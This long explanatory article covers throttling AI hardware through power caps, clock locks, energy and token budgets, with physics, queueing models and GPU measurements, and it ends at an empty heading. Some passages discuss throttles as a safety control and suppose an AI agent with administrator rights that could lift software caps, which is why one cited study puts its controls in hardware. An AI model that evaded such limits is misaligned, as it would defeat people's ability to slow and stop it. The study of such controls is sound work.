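# Limiting the power, heat or speed of AI systems: how it is done, what it costs, and whether it makes them safer

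## What can be limited, and for what purpose

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is a program running on computer chips, which use electricity for every step of the calculation. Whoever controls the chips, the building that houses them or the service that sells access to the program can make the system compute more slowly, or less often, than its hardware allows. Any mechanism that does this is a throttle. Data-centre operators throttle their chips to save energy and to stay within what the local grid can supply. Some AI safety researchers propose throttles because a system that works slowly, or uses less computation for each answer, may do less damage before people notice and stop it.

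The two groups often use the same controls for opposite purposes, so readers can easily mistake evidence from one group as support for the other.

### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is power multiplied by time, and electricity bills count it in kilowatt-hours (1,000 watts for one hour). *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with language models on NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) rated at 700 watts. At that power, the chip uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour and 16.8 in a day. A rack, or cabinet, of next-generation AI servers may draw up to 130 kilowatts, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026).

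Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, according to *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a study by Umland, Goetzler and colleagues of how to reuse that heat. A chip that draws 700 watts gives off about 700 watts of heat, so limiting its heat in effect limits its power. Limiting temperature is a little different because temperature also depends on cooling, and a chip can draw more power at the same temperature when the coolant is colder. NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, can reach about 85 °C before it slows itself down, and *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) adds that operators usually keep their chips well below that.

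Power limits and temperature limits both work by slowing the chip's clock, the signal that paces its cores. A slower clock means fewer operations per second and less power. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a reference page for programmers, lists the reasons a GPU lowers its clock, including a power limit set by an operator, overheating of the chip or its memory, and an emergency brake signal from the power supply. In emergencies, the clock slows by half or more.

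### Computation and its rate

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The H200's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that people in the field use "compute" for both the total number of operations and the rate. This causes a good deal of confusion about limits.

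The technical appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre for the Future of Life Institute, define both the total computation behind an AI system's answer and the rate of computation. The total includes the operations that produced the answer, those that trained the model, and those of any earlier AI system whose output went into the training. A cap on this total mostly restricts how large a model anyone may train. The rate is the computation for the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a model that runs steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster of chips serving it, so a cap on the rate restricts how fast a finished model may run.

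### Training, inference and waiting for memory

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) using large amounts of data, and then deploy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Once the model is deployed, many copies can run at once, and the work they do when people use them is called inference. A throttle on training delays a new model, while a throttle on inference slows an existing one. Amazon Web Services estimates that inference accounts for nearly 90% of the energy a model uses over its life, according to *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026). That is a vendor's figure, and the share must vary with how heavily people use the model.

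A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power for a short time and decode as drawing lower power over many steps.

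The reason is the limited rate at which data moves from the chip's memory to its cores. The H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second from memory, and its peak arithmetic speed divided by that figure is about 206 operations per byte. Work that needs more operations per byte than this is compute-bound, meaning that it is limited by arithmetic speed and a slower clock slows it down. Work that needs fewer is memory-bound, meaning that the cores have to wait for data, so a somewhat slower clock may not slow the work. Prefill is compute-bound because it does its multiplications on many tokens at once. Decode for a single user is memory-bound because it fetches each two-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, which leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

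Operators reduce some of the waste by batching, which means serving many requests together so that each weight read from memory is used for more than one request. Ma and colleagues found that serving 32 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per token more than twentyfold.

Memory-bound work draws little power on some chips but not on others. On the H200, decode mostly drew less than half of the chip's rated power. On two much smaller devices, a laptop GPU and an embedded module, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that average power stayed constant whatever the input, because moving data in and out of memory takes a large share of a small chip's power.

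### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it bounds | Where people can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Power ceiling | Watts at any moment | Chip, server or whole data centre |
| Energy budget | Joules or kilowatt-hours over a stated period | Server or data centre, with a meter and a rule for pausing or slowing work |
| Compute rate cap | FLOP/s while the system runs | Chip design, the size of the connected cluster, or law |
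| Token budget | Tokens read or written for one task | Model service |

An energy budget allows more operating schedules than the equivalent power ceiling. Suppose an operator gives an H200 a budget of 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, half of what it would use at full power. Ignoring idle power, the chip can run at full power for twelve hours and then stop, which is a duty cycle of 50%, or run all day at 350 watts. A ceiling of 350 watts rules out the first schedule. Which schedule gets more work done depends on how power varies with clock speed.

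Most of these limits are already ordinary settings. The manual for NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, documents a command that caps power in watts, either for the GPU alone or for the whole module around it. Other commands lock the clock of the compute cores at a chosen frequency or set a target temperature. AMD's *GPU violations* describes similar clock limits on some MI300X chips, which let an operator lower peak power before the hardware throttles itself. A power cap has no effect until the chip's power draw reaches it, whereas a locked clock applies all the time.

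A building's electricity meter also counts the energy used for cooling and lost in power distribution. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the best liquid-cooled sites today could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08. A site with a 100-megawatt limit at the meter would then have about 93 megawatts for its servers. In their simulations, liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. An operator with an inefficient site could therefore meet a tighter limit at the meter by improving the cooling, without slowing any chips. That saves energy, but the limit has failed if its purpose was to make the AI run slower.

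The model service is the natural place to set token budgets because it already counts tokens for billing. OpenAI lets developers set a maximum number of output tokens, at which the response stops. Anthropic's *Task budgets* cover an entire agentic loop, in which a model repeatedly takes an action and receives the result. As the budget runs down, the model can wrap up and report its progress. Anthropic says a separate effort setting trades thoroughness for fewer tokens within a response.

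A token budget is also a rough energy budget. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy rose almost linearly with the number of output tokens. The conversion holds only while the model, chip and batch size stay the same. Because batching has a twentyfold effect on energy use, the same thousand tokens can require very different amounts of electricity.

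Laws could in principle limit all of these, but most proposals would limit computation. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, for instance, proposes a rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H200s. Sastry and colleagues give the usual reasons for focusing on computation: large computing clusters are hard to hide, their owners can refuse access, their operations can be counted, and only a few companies make the chips. Data and software have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

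### A later answer or a different answer

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second and needs 10,000 tokens to reason through a problem and write the solution. It finishes in 200 seconds. A throttle that halves its speed doubles the time to 400 seconds, but the model performs the same operations in the same order. The answer is therefore the same, apart from the randomness that services usually build into the choice of words.

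With the throttle removed and a budget of 5,000 tokens imposed, the model stops after 100 seconds, sooner than before but with half the reasoning. The lost reasoning may not matter on an easy question, but it can on a hard one. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* tells developers that larger reasoning budgets can improve answers to complex problems, though the model may not use all of a very large one. If the budget is a hard cut-off and hidden reasoning uses it up, the user gets no visible answer.

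So limiting the rate of computation delays the answer, while limiting the total can change it. With a deadline, a rate limit also limits the total, because total computation is rate multiplied by time. If the user in this example gives up after 300 seconds, the half-speed model will have produced only 7,500 tokens and no finished solution. Without a deadline, even a very low rate doesn't restrict the total, whether the work is harmful or useful.

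Ten copies of a model, each running at a tenth of normal speed, can do as much work per day as one copy at full speed if the work can be split into independent pieces. A rate cap on each copy is therefore a much weaker limit than a cap on the whole system, and if a proposal does not specify which it means, the strength of its limit is unclear.

### What counts as success

Four measures of usefulness recur in the evidence. Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes per second, usually measured in tokens. Latency is the wait for one piece of work. Quality is how good or correct the answers are. Tasks completed is the number of whole jobs the system finishes successfully within its time and budget. Improving one measure can worsen another. A larger batch raises throughput but can lengthen each user's wait, while a tight token budget can shorten the wait but lower the quality of the answer.

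Few experiments measure all four. Ma and colleagues recorded speed and energy but not the quality of answers, which is defensible for a clock setting that leaves the computation unchanged, but would not be for a token budget or a switch to a smaller model. Ali and colleagues reviewed 123 studies of energy-saving methods and found that researchers across the field evaluate the relationships between energy, latency and accuracy inconsistently.

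For saving energy, the ideal throttle has no noticeable effect on performance. Ma and colleagues locked the H200's clock at a lower frequency and saved up to 32% of the energy used in memory-bound decode, while losing less than 1% of throughput.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for controls inside the chip that reduce performance a great deal for a small change in resources. In simulation, their best controls cut performance by up to 80% when only an eighth of a resource remained. They treat capability as a mixture of output quality and throughput. They argue that someone running a throttled AI must either accept the same answers much later, which gives people time to investigate, or keep up the speed by switching to a weaker model, which is less of a threat. They tested how much the hardware slows down, but did not test this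 argument.

The purpose of a limit also determines who must be unable to remove it. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can change the settings in nvidia-smi. That is fine for an operator who wants a lower electricity bill, but Ma and Forzani assume that an AI agent may have those rights itself, so they place their controls where no software can reach them.

It is hard to serve both purposes with one throttle, because a clock lock that reduces an honest user's throughput by less than 1% also reduces a misbehaving agent's by less than 1% when the agent is doing the same kind of work on the same chip. To do better, a throttle must be selective, meaning it slows the work it targets more than other work on the same hardware. Ma and Forzani dropped clock frequency from their list of candidates because it was not selective enough.

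## What physics and queueing theory predict

Engineers have simple formulas for how slowing a chip's clock changes its power, its temperature and the wait for its answers. Together, the formulas predict how much throttling should reduce the chip's useful work. Real chips deviate from them, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion, so each formula's assumptions matter.

### How each throttle works

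A GPU's firmware, the low-level software that ships with the chip, enforces a power cap by repeatedly measuring the power draw and adjusting the clock speed and voltage. It lowers them when the draw is above the limit and raises them again, up to the chip's maximum, when the draw is below it. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU workloads on scientific computing clusters, reports that each GPU manages its own power this way and that the draw can still briefly spike above the rating.

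A power cap limits average power. Intel's version for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server, keeps the average over a set time window below the limit, according to *How to Increase Energy Efficiency with a Single Linux Command* (2025). In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran heavy loads on NVIDIA's B200, a newer data-centre GPU with a 1,000-watt limit. The chip drew about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds, and programs ran 13 to 21% faster during that time than afterwards.

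After that, the loop settles at the clock speed where average power equals the cap. Each program has only one such speed, because power always rises with clock speed. The time a program takes is then roughly the energy it needs divided by the cap, so a program that needs less energy runs faster under the same cap. Liu and colleagues rewrote a matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, so that it moved less data around the B200. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, gained up to 3% in a similar way on NVIDIA's H100, the H200's predecessor. Users can therefore recover a few percent of a capped chip's speed by improving their software.

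Clock locking has no such loop. The operator chooses a frequency and the hardware lowers the voltage to match, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains. (DVFS, dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, means changing the two together.) Power then varies with the workload. The firmware can still override the lock, but *Minos* reports that it typically does so only when the chip exceeds its rated power. Operators can also set a maximum frequency and let the firmware choose any frequency below it.

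Duty cycling repeatedly pauses the chip without changing its clock speed. Average power is the running power times the duty cycle (the fraction of time the chip runs), plus the idle power times the fraction of time it is paused.

A token bucket limits how much work enters a system. Its tokens are permits, not the tokens of text that a language model produces. Suppose a bucket holds at most 600 permits and gains five per second, and each request to a model uses up one. When the bucket is empty, the service delays or refuses new requests. In any period of t seconds it admits at most 600 + 5t requests. That comes to 18,600 in an hour, 3% more than the refill rate alone would allow. But a user who has sent nothing for two minutes can send 600 requests at once, so the bucket limits the hourly total much more tightly than the number of requests in any one second. A token bucket can also be built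 into a chip, with each permit allowing an operation instead of a request.

### Slowing down or pausing

The transistors in a chip use energy whenever they switch, because each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. The resulting dynamic power is

P = C V² f

where V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C combines the capacitance with the share of the chip that is switching. The chip also draws power that doesn't depend on the clock, including current that leaks through transistors when they are not switching. *Going green* (2022) models GPUs in this way, as a constant idle power plus a term in V² f.

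Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, dynamic power falls with the cube of the clock speed. At 80% of full speed, dynamic power is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its full-speed value.

An illustrative 700-watt chip uses 500 watts of dynamic power and 200 watts of fixed power. At 80% of its clock speed, it draws 500 × 0.8³ + 200 = 456 watts. If the work is compute-bound, the chip still does 80% as much of it. An operator could reach the same average power by switching the chip between full power and a 100-watt idle state, but it would then run only 59% of the time and do 59% as much work.

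The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a 700-watt chip limited to 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If the chip runs all day at 350 watts, it does 67% of its normal work. If it runs at full power and then stops, it does only 42%, because it draws 100 watts while idle and so can run for only ten hours instead of twelve.

But slowing a chip too far increases the energy it uses per unit of work, because it draws its fixed power for longer. The illustrative chip uses the least energy per unit of work at about 58% of its full clock speed, where it uses 27% less than at full speed. At 30% it uses slightly more than at full speed. *The Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule* (2014) found the same U-shaped curve on a mobile processor, with the minimum at around 700 MHz.

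The clock speed that uses the least energy rises as fixed power grows. *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of the Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule for Nanometer-scale Application Processors* (2015) found that background power, the power drawn by everything around the processor, affects this speed more than any other factor. When the background draws as much power as the processor itself, the best clock speed is close to the maximum. Finishing at full speed and then stopping, called race-to-halt, makes sense only if the best clock speed is above what the chip can reach. For a very small power budget, the best schedule combines a slower clock with pauses. With less than 250 watts on average, the illustrative chip gets the most done by running at about 46% of its full clock speed and pausing when it has used up its allowance.

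### Where the cube law fails

The cube law assumes that the voltage can keep falling. Real chips have a minimum voltage, and once they reach it, slowing the clock reduces power only in proportion to clock speed. Duty cycling can then allow more work than a slower clock at the same power, rather than less. If the illustrative chip were fixed at one voltage, it would have to slow to 51% of its full clock speed to reach 456 watts, while pausing would allow 59% of the work.

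Liu and colleagues measured the B200's voltage at different clock speeds. Voltage is flat at low speeds and rises steeply near the maximum, and under a power cap it drops much less than the clock speed does. The cube law therefore predicts too large a drop in power when this chip slows down, and it becomes less accurate the further the clock speed falls.

Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, replaced the cube with a curve in two parts. They ran molecular simulations and a stress test on four NVIDIA GPU models, from the A40 to the H200. Below a transition frequency f_t, power rises in a straight line with the clock. Above it, power is

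W = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

where W₀ is the baseline power and a₂ measures how steeply the curve bends. The two-part curve usually fitted the measurements to within 1%. For compute-bound work, setting the derivative of f/W to zero gives the most efficient clock as √(f_t² + W₀/a₂). Afzal and colleagues give it as roughly √(W₀/a₂), which is a good approximation only when the baseline term is much larger than f_t². Either way, a high baseline favours a fast clock and a steep curve favours a slow one, and the full expression never falls below the transition frequency. An operator who slows a chip past that point is no longer saving energy per unit of compute-bound work. The transition varied widely from one program to another, so no single clock is best for a whole data centre.

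The shape of the power curve also depends on the type of chip. Afzal and colleagues found that power on Intel server CPUs rose almost linearly with clock speed across the whole range, with no sign of a cubic relationship.

A slower clock reduces the speed of memory-bound work less than the theory predicts, as the H200 decode results showed, and it may also save less power. In those experiments, Ma and colleagues found that a clock five times slower cut decode power by a factor of only about 1.5. The cube law would predict a factor of 3.4 for the illustrative chip. But that chip starts at 700 watts, while the H200 was drawing less than half its rated power before its clock was slowed, and much of that power doesn't depend on the clock.

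### Heat and short bursts

The simplest thermal model treats a chip and its cooler as one lump of material. At a steady power, the difference in temperature between the lump and the coolant equals the power multiplied by the thermal resistance. This resistance is measured in degrees per watt and is lower for better coolers. Suppose the coolant is at 30 °C, the resistance is 0.1 °C per watt, and the firmware slows the chip at 80 °C. The chip can run at 500 watts indefinitely. At 700 watts it would eventually reach 100 °C, so the firmware would slow it before then.

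Heating takes time because the lump has to absorb the energy. The time constant is the thermal resistance multiplied by the heat capacity, and in each time constant the difference between the current and final temperatures shrinks by about 63%. With a heat capacity of 200 joules per degree, the time constant is 20 seconds. A chip that has been idling at 100 watts starts at 40 °C and can run at 700 watts for about 22 seconds before it reaches the limit. If it has been working steadily at 456 watts, it starts at about 76 °C and can run at 700 watts for only four seconds.

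Chip designers exploit this. *Computational Sprinting* proposed switching on extra processor cores in mobile devices for less than a second at a time, producing more heat than the device could remove for long, because people often use their phones in short bursts. Intel's Turbo Boost is a commercial example. According to *Making data center computations fast, but not so furious* (2017), it raises the clock speed and voltage above their normal levels for short periods, depending on the chip's temperature and power.

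Bursts don't raise the long-run limit on average power, because in this model the average temperature depends only on the average power. A chip that never exceeds 80 °C therefore can't average more than 500 watts over a long period. A heat limit behaves much like a token bucket, with unused heat capacity in place of permits. It restricts long computations but has no effect on one that finishes within the burst.

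*HeatCache* (2026) uses this idea to schedule language-model work on liquid-cooled GPUs. It models each GPU as four connected lumps (the silicon, the contact with the cold plate, the coolant and the radiator) and calculates a "heat budget", the energy they can still absorb before the chip has to slow down. Using more lumps makes the model more realistic because the silicon heats up much faster than the coolant.

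Higher temperatures also increase power use. *Optimizing performance per watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (2014) describes how a faster clock heats the chip, and a hotter chip needs a higher voltage to keep its timing, which uses more power and heats it further. It is therefore better to slow a chip early than after it overheats. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) describes software that did this on a fanless device running image recognition. The software lowered the clock in stages before the chip overheated, and the device kept 81.4% of the throughput of a fan-cooled setup.

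### Waiting for an answer

A throttled server may finish as much work as before and still become much less pleasant to use. Queueing theory shows why. Its standard starting point, the M/M/1 queue, has one server that handles requests one at a time, with random gaps between arrivals and random amounts of work per request. If the server can finish μ requests per second and λ arrive, the mean time from arrival to answer is

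1 / (μ − λ)

so the time depends on the spare capacity.

Suppose a server can finish ten requests per second and seven arrive, a load of 70%. The mean response time is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a second. At 80% speed, the server can finish eight requests per second and the mean response time is 1/(8 − 7), or one second, so a 20% slowdown triples the response time. At 70% speed, capacity equals demand and the queue grows without limit, because the server sits idle whenever the queue happens to be empty and has no spare speed to catch up later.

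The table applies the cube law for power and the queueing formula to the illustrative chip at a light load and at the 70% load.

| Clock speed | Power while working | Mean response time, 3 requests per second | Mean response time, 7 requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 W | 0.14 s | 0.33 s |
| 90% | 565 W | 0.17 s | 0.50 s |
| 80% | 456 W | 0.20 s | 1.00 s |
| 75% | 411 W | 0.22 s | 2.00 s |
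| 70% | 372 W | 0.25 s | Grows without end |

At 80% speed the server still answers all seven requests per second, but it is busy 87.5% of the time instead of 70%. If it draws 100 watts when idle, its average power falls from 520 to about 412 watts, a saving of 21%. An operator who measured only energy and throughput would miss that users wait three times as long. With the lighter load, they would wait 1.4 times as long and might not notice.

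Duty cycling does worse here. A fully busy chip draws 456 watts at a 59% duty cycle, the same as at the 80% clock, but the server can finish only 5.9 requests per second. If seven requests arrive per second, the backlog grows by more than 3,800 requests an hour.

The M/M/1 queue is only a crude picture of a language-model service. Batching lets such a service absorb some extra demand with little delay until the chip runs out of memory or arithmetic capacity. The formula also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the wait, which is reasonable for many separate users but wrong for an AI agent that needs each answer before it can take its next step. If an agent spends ten seconds per step on the model and ten seconds running other software, it completes 180 steps an hour. Slowing the model to 80% of its normal speed stretches each step to 22.5 seconds, so the agent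 completes 160 steps an hour, only 11% fewer, and no queue builds up.

### Dividing a budget among chips

A server's maximum power includes its CPU, memory and other parts, so capping its GPUs lowers the total by a smaller percentage. In *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, Ding, Antepara and colleagues describe servers at a US national laboratory with four GPUs rated at 400 watts each and another 740 watts for the other parts. Capping every GPU at 100 watts cuts the GPUs' allowance by 75%, but it cuts the server's maximum by only about half, from 2,340 to 1,140 watts.

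Ma, Subramaniyan and Wang (2025), in *Power Capping of GPU Servers for Machine Learning Inference Optimization*, built a controller called CapGPU that keeps a whole server within a power limit. They first showed why the controller needs to slow both the CPU and the GPU, using an image-recognition test in which the CPU prepared pictures and the GPU classified them. With the CPU at its slowest clock and the GPU running fast, the GPU often had to wait for pictures, and the server processed 5.3 images per second. Slowing only the GPU gave 5.9 images per second, and slowing both moderately gave 6.4. All three settings drew between 406 and 421 watts.

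CapGPU automates that compromise, and its loop takes four seconds:

1. A meter reports the server's average power over the last period, and monitors report how much work each chip has done.
2. The controller predicts how the power would change with different clocks, using a formula in which each chip's power rises in a straight line with its frequency.
3. It plans the clocks several periods ahead, keeping power close to the target. It favours the busiest chips and rules out any clock that would make a task miss its deadline.
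4. It applies the first step of the plan, measures again and makes a new plan.

To account for deadlines, CapGPU assumes that the time a task takes grows in proportion to (f_max/f)^0.91. Under that assumption, halving a GPU's clock speed would make the task take about 1.9 times as long.

Ma, Subramaniyan and Wang report that the straight-line power formula accounts for 96% of the variation in their measurements. This is weak evidence against the cube law, because a straight line fitted to a perfect cube would account for about 94% over the same range of GPU clocks. The controller can tolerate error in the formula because it measures the real power every four seconds and corrects its plan.

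On a server with three V100 GPUs, CapGPU settled at its power target with less fluctuation than the alternatives. Controlling the CPU alone could not bring the server to its 900-watt target, because most of the power went to the GPUs. The GPUs in those tests were classifying images, and power may be harder to control when a language model alternates between prefill and decode. CapGPU also fails if no combination of clock speeds reaches the target. For that case, Ma, Subramaniyan and Wang suggest other measures, such as slowing the memory. Four seconds is also long compared with the bursts that firmware allows.

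CapGPU keeps performance as high as it can under the limit, so it would make the limit less effective as a way to slow an AI system down.

### Predictions that measurement can test

The most direct test is to cap a busy, compute-bound chip and measure how much throughput it loses. For the illustrative chip, cutting power from 700 to 456 watts should reduce throughput by 20% under the cube law and by 49% if the voltage cannot fall at all. Measured power-cap curves for real chips should lie between the two, and closer to the cube law for mild caps than for severe ones.

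A lower clock should also slow prefill (processing the prompt) more than decode (generating the answer). *PowerSlider* (2026) uses this difference to cut power use when the grid is short of electricity. It profiled a code-writing model on NVIDIA's A100 at clocks from 210 to 1,410 MHz, and its scheduler slows the GPUs running decode before those running prefill. If the difference were small on other chips or with large batches, a uniform cap would work just as well there.

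Throttling a working service should raise response times well before it reduces throughput, and the rise should be steeper the busier the service already is. A throttle that seems harmless in a trial on a lightly loaded cluster could therefore cause long delays at peak hours.

The formulas also treat chips of the same model as identical. Kuruppu and colleagues point out that manufacturers switch off faulty parts of each chip, so two H100s with the same specifications can differ inside. Liu and colleagues found that even the two halves of a single B200 can run at different clock speeds under a power cap, because the halves have similar power budgets and the one with more working cores has less power per core. When many chips work on one AI model and must wait for each other at every step, they can go only as fast as the slowest chip, so a power cap could slow the work more than it slows the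 average chip.

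## Measurements on real chips

Researchers have tested power caps and locked clocks on language models running on hardware from data-centre GPUs to phones. In one experiment, a cap at 40% of the chip's rated power barely reduced speed, while in another, a cap at 50% reduced it by two-thirds. Much of the difference comes from how much power each workload needed without a cap.

### Caps that never take effect

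Ma and colleagues compared power caps with locked clock speeds on one H200, a GPU rated at 700 watts. They ran five models of about 4 billion weights each, under five caps from 280 to 700 watts and at five clock settings from 390 to 1,980 MHz.

When the GPU handled one request at a time and generated answers of 1,000 tokens, it drew between 150 and 215 watts under every cap tested. Even the lowest cap was too high to limit the GPU's power, and throughput varied by less than 2%. Ma and colleagues use the term "power-capping illusion" for cases like this, where an operator sets a cap, sees the GPU running below it and wrongly concludes that the cap is working.

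Locking the clock at 780 MHz, about 40% of the top setting, cut the energy used in decode by 21 to 32% on answers of this length. Throughput usually fell by about 1% or less, though one model lost 4% at the largest batch size. Raising the clock above 1,590 MHz increased power by about 9% with almost no gain in speed.

A power cap can slow a GPU when it generates many long answers at once. To produce each new token, a standard model rereads stored data about all the earlier ones (the key-value cache), which grows with every token of every answer. With 32 requests at a time, the GPU drew no more than 292 watts when answers stayed below about 1,000 tokens. With large batches and much longer answers, the draw approached 700 watts, and the 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%. One model, which replaces most of the growing cache with a fixed-size store, kept its speed.

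In those conditions a cap lowers the clock much as a lock does, and the best cap saved about as much energy as the best lock. The possible savings were also smaller. At 16,000 tokens or more, the two models with the most common cache design needed a clock of 1,590 MHz to lose no more than 5% of their speed, which saved less than 10% of their energy.

Bole Ma, the paper's first author, omits this boundary from a summary for general readers, Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*. The summary tells operators that capping a fleet of inference GPUs saves nothing, which is too strong a claim for a busy service that generates long answers.

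Some of the saving from clock locking also depends on the test software. Ma and colleagues ran it in a mode that leaves the GPU idle while the CPU prepares each small piece of work. At the normal clock and with 1,000-token answers, the GPU was busy less than half the time, so the extra time needed at a slower clock could fit into the idle periods. Software that removes these idle periods would bring the power draw closer to the cap and change how the clock affects speed. The experiments also used small models on one GPU, so the 32% saving may not apply to large models that run on many GPUs.

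### A cliff at 300 watts

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, tested a much larger model and found a cap that took effect very suddenly. They split Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, across two NVIDIA Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 600 watts.

The model solved maths problems one at a time and generated about 48 tokens per second under caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts. Each GPU drew about 420 watts when the cap allowed it, so the two higher caps had no effect. The 400-watt cap reduced power slightly without slowing the model. At 300 watts, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1, to roughly 15 tokens per second, and the energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts.

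Energy rose because the rest of the server kept drawing nearly the same power while each token took three times as long. Its CPUs, fans, power supplies and other parts accounted for 41 to 45% of the total. Together, the two figures imply that the whole server's power fell by only about a fifth, while its speed fell by two-thirds.

Luo and colleagues attribute the cliff to a slower clock but don't explain why it is so steep. The H200 results suggest a reason. On that chip, slowing the clock by a factor of five reduced decode power by a factor of only 1.5. Going from 420 to 300 watts requires a reduction by a factor of 1.4, so if the Blackwell GPU behaves similarly, its clock may have to fall to between a third and a half of normal speed. At that speed, the cores could replace memory as the bottleneck. This explanation is tentative because the two chips use different kinds of memory, and the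 firmware may have slowed the clock more than it needed to.

The same cap did little harm when chat requests arrived at four per second. At 300 watts the server used 1.167 joules per token, 4% less than at 400 watts. If both GPUs drew their full 300 watts, throughput must have fallen by about a tenth.

Batching probably limited the fall in throughput. When each step takes longer, more requests arrive in the meantime and join the batch, so the GPU serves more requests each time it reads the weights. The server also had spare capacity. It could generate nearly 1,500 tokens per second at higher loads, and this load required fewer than 1,200. But the test recorded only throughput and energy, and users may have waited noticeably longer for their answers.

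Luo and colleagues did not repeat the test for a third workload, an agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. The agent sends one request at a time, like the maths test, so a 300-watt cap would probably slow its writing as much. The cap would have much less effect while the agent runs commands and tests, because the two GPUs together then draw only about 150 watts. The agent should therefore lose less than two-thirds of its speed overall.

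An energy budget would restrict this agent more than a power cap would. Each task used about 0.83 kilowatt-hours across the whole server, so a budget of 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day would cover about ten tasks. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the chat service did at its busiest, so the same budget would allow a lone agent far fewer tokens than a busy chatbot. An operator could narrow this gap by running many agents on the same GPUs and batching their requests.

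### Slowing a service without missing its deadline

An operator can avoid a cliff by monitoring how long requests take and adjusting the clock speed accordingly. *Safety-Constrained Contextual Bandit for Dynamic Power Management*, by Esfandiari, Rajshekar and colleagues, describes a controller called HALO that does this. "Safety" in the title means keeping response times within a target, not protecting against dangerous AI.

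HALO sends a steady stream of test requests to the model. Every 30 seconds, it calculates the time within which 95% of them finished and compares this with a target, such as ten seconds. If the time is below 40% of the target, HALO may only lower the GPU's maximum clock speed. If the time is above 95% of the target, HALO may only raise the maximum. In between, it may raise the maximum, lower it or leave it unchanged. A learning algorithm chooses among the permitted changes based on how earlier changes affected energy and delay.

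Esfandiari and colleagues tested HALO on one RTX PRO 6000, the same GPU model that showed the cliff. They replayed twelve hours of coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with some removed to suit a single GPU, and answered them with a 24-billion-weight model. HALO cut the GPU's energy use by 39.4% and its average power from 424 to 257 watts. Throughput fell by 0.2%, and the mean response time rose by 54.8%, from 1.01 to 1.56 seconds.

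Throughput barely changed because the replay sent the same requests at the same times in both runs. Requests waited longer instead, as queueing theory predicts.

HALO saved more energy when the GPU had more spare capacity or the time target was looser. With HALO, a 7-billion-weight model that left the GPU plenty of spare capacity used half as much energy but took 2.7 times as long to answer. A 32-billion-weight model that nearly filled the GPU used 21% less energy and took 19% longer. When Esfandiari and colleagues tightened the target for the 24-billion-weight model from ten seconds to five, the energy saving fell from 39% to 15%.

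Most of HALO's benefit at normal load comes from its response-time thresholds. A fixed rule with the same thresholds but no learning saved 41% of the energy and never missed the target, while HALO missed it four times. Learning helped only when the load doubled, where HALO saved 36% of the energy and the fixed rule saved 11%. However, HALO missed the target 24 times at that load, while the fixed rule still never missed it.

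Delays matter more when each request has to wait for the answer to the one before. Ifath and Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows*, tested a chain of such requests on an A100 with Llama-2-7B, an older model. The model summarised a long document piece by piece, revising its summary at each step. Lowering the power cap by 40%, from 250 to 150 watts, made the work take longer and saved only 12.6% of the energy with one serving program and up to 21% with another.

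Ifath and Haque also tested a search assistant. Raising the cap above about 200 watts did not make it answer faster. Batch size had a bigger effect than the cap. Larger batches cut the assistant's energy per token by a factor of up to 2.6, because all its requests began with the same long instructions and the GPU could reuse its work on them. In the summarising chain, larger batches increased the energy per token. An operator who needs to save power would therefore do well to consider batch size first, but the best setting depends on how the requests relate to each other.

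### Training under a power cap

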